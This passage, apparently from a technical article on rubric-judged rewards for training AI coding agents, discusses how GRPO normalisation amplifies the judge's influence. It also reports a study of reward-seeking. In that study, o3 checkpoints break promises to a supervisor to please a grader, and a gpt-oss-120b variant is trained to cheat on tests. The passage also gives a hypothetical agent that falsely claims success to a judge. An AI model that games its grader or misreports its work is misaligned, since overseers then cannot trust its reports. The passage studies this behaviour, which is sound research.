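The limit on the rubric's weight has no effect in a group where every attempt fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the weight. Suppose four attempted repairs have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, and the first three fail their tests. If the fourth also fails, the first has an advantage of +1.41, the same as if the rubric score were the whole reward. If the fourth passes, the first has an advantage of only +0.04. The judge therefore has the most influence when the agent is furthest from success, which is also when judges give the most undeserved credit. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation,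 so it would keep the rubric's influence at 40 per cent of its full size in both cases.

The published gains of *SWE-TRACE* on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence about the rubric reward by itself, because the system also uses new training examples and a guided search at test time. *DRACO* (2026) is a better test because it trains agents on rubric verdicts alone, with no signal of whether they completed the task. Completion on AppWorld, where programs check the final state, rose by 15.9 percentage points, and the method did at least as well as training on the verifier's results with the same budget. The GLM 4.6 run described earlier provides similar evidence, since it improved on an unrelated benchmark after rubric training.

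Rubric rewards can therefore teach an agent real skills. The safest way to confirm that they have is to measure completion with a verifier not used in training, as *DRACO* did. If no such verifier exists, a stronger judge from another developer should grade a sample at regular intervals, with and without the rubric.

### When the model learns what the grader wants

The model in CHERRL may have learned to praise itself because answers with self-praise scored higher, without knowing anything about its judge. A more capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

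Such a model is hard to recognise when the grader and the developer prefer the same behaviour, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the two disagree. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, their preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how models behave, so if the copies act differently, it must be because of what they believe about those preferences.

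They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The later version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, the model also tended to favour the grader's style over that of users or developers more strongly as training went on.

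In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues evaluated a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results suggest that fixing rubrics one exploit at a time has limits, because a model that seeks the grader's approval can look for another way to get it. For example, an agent might admit that it failed to archive last month's copy because it expects the judge to reward honesty, but claim success once it believes the judge rewards only completion. The results don't show that rubric training in particular causes reward-seeking. The o3 versions are also old and aren't the model that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others.
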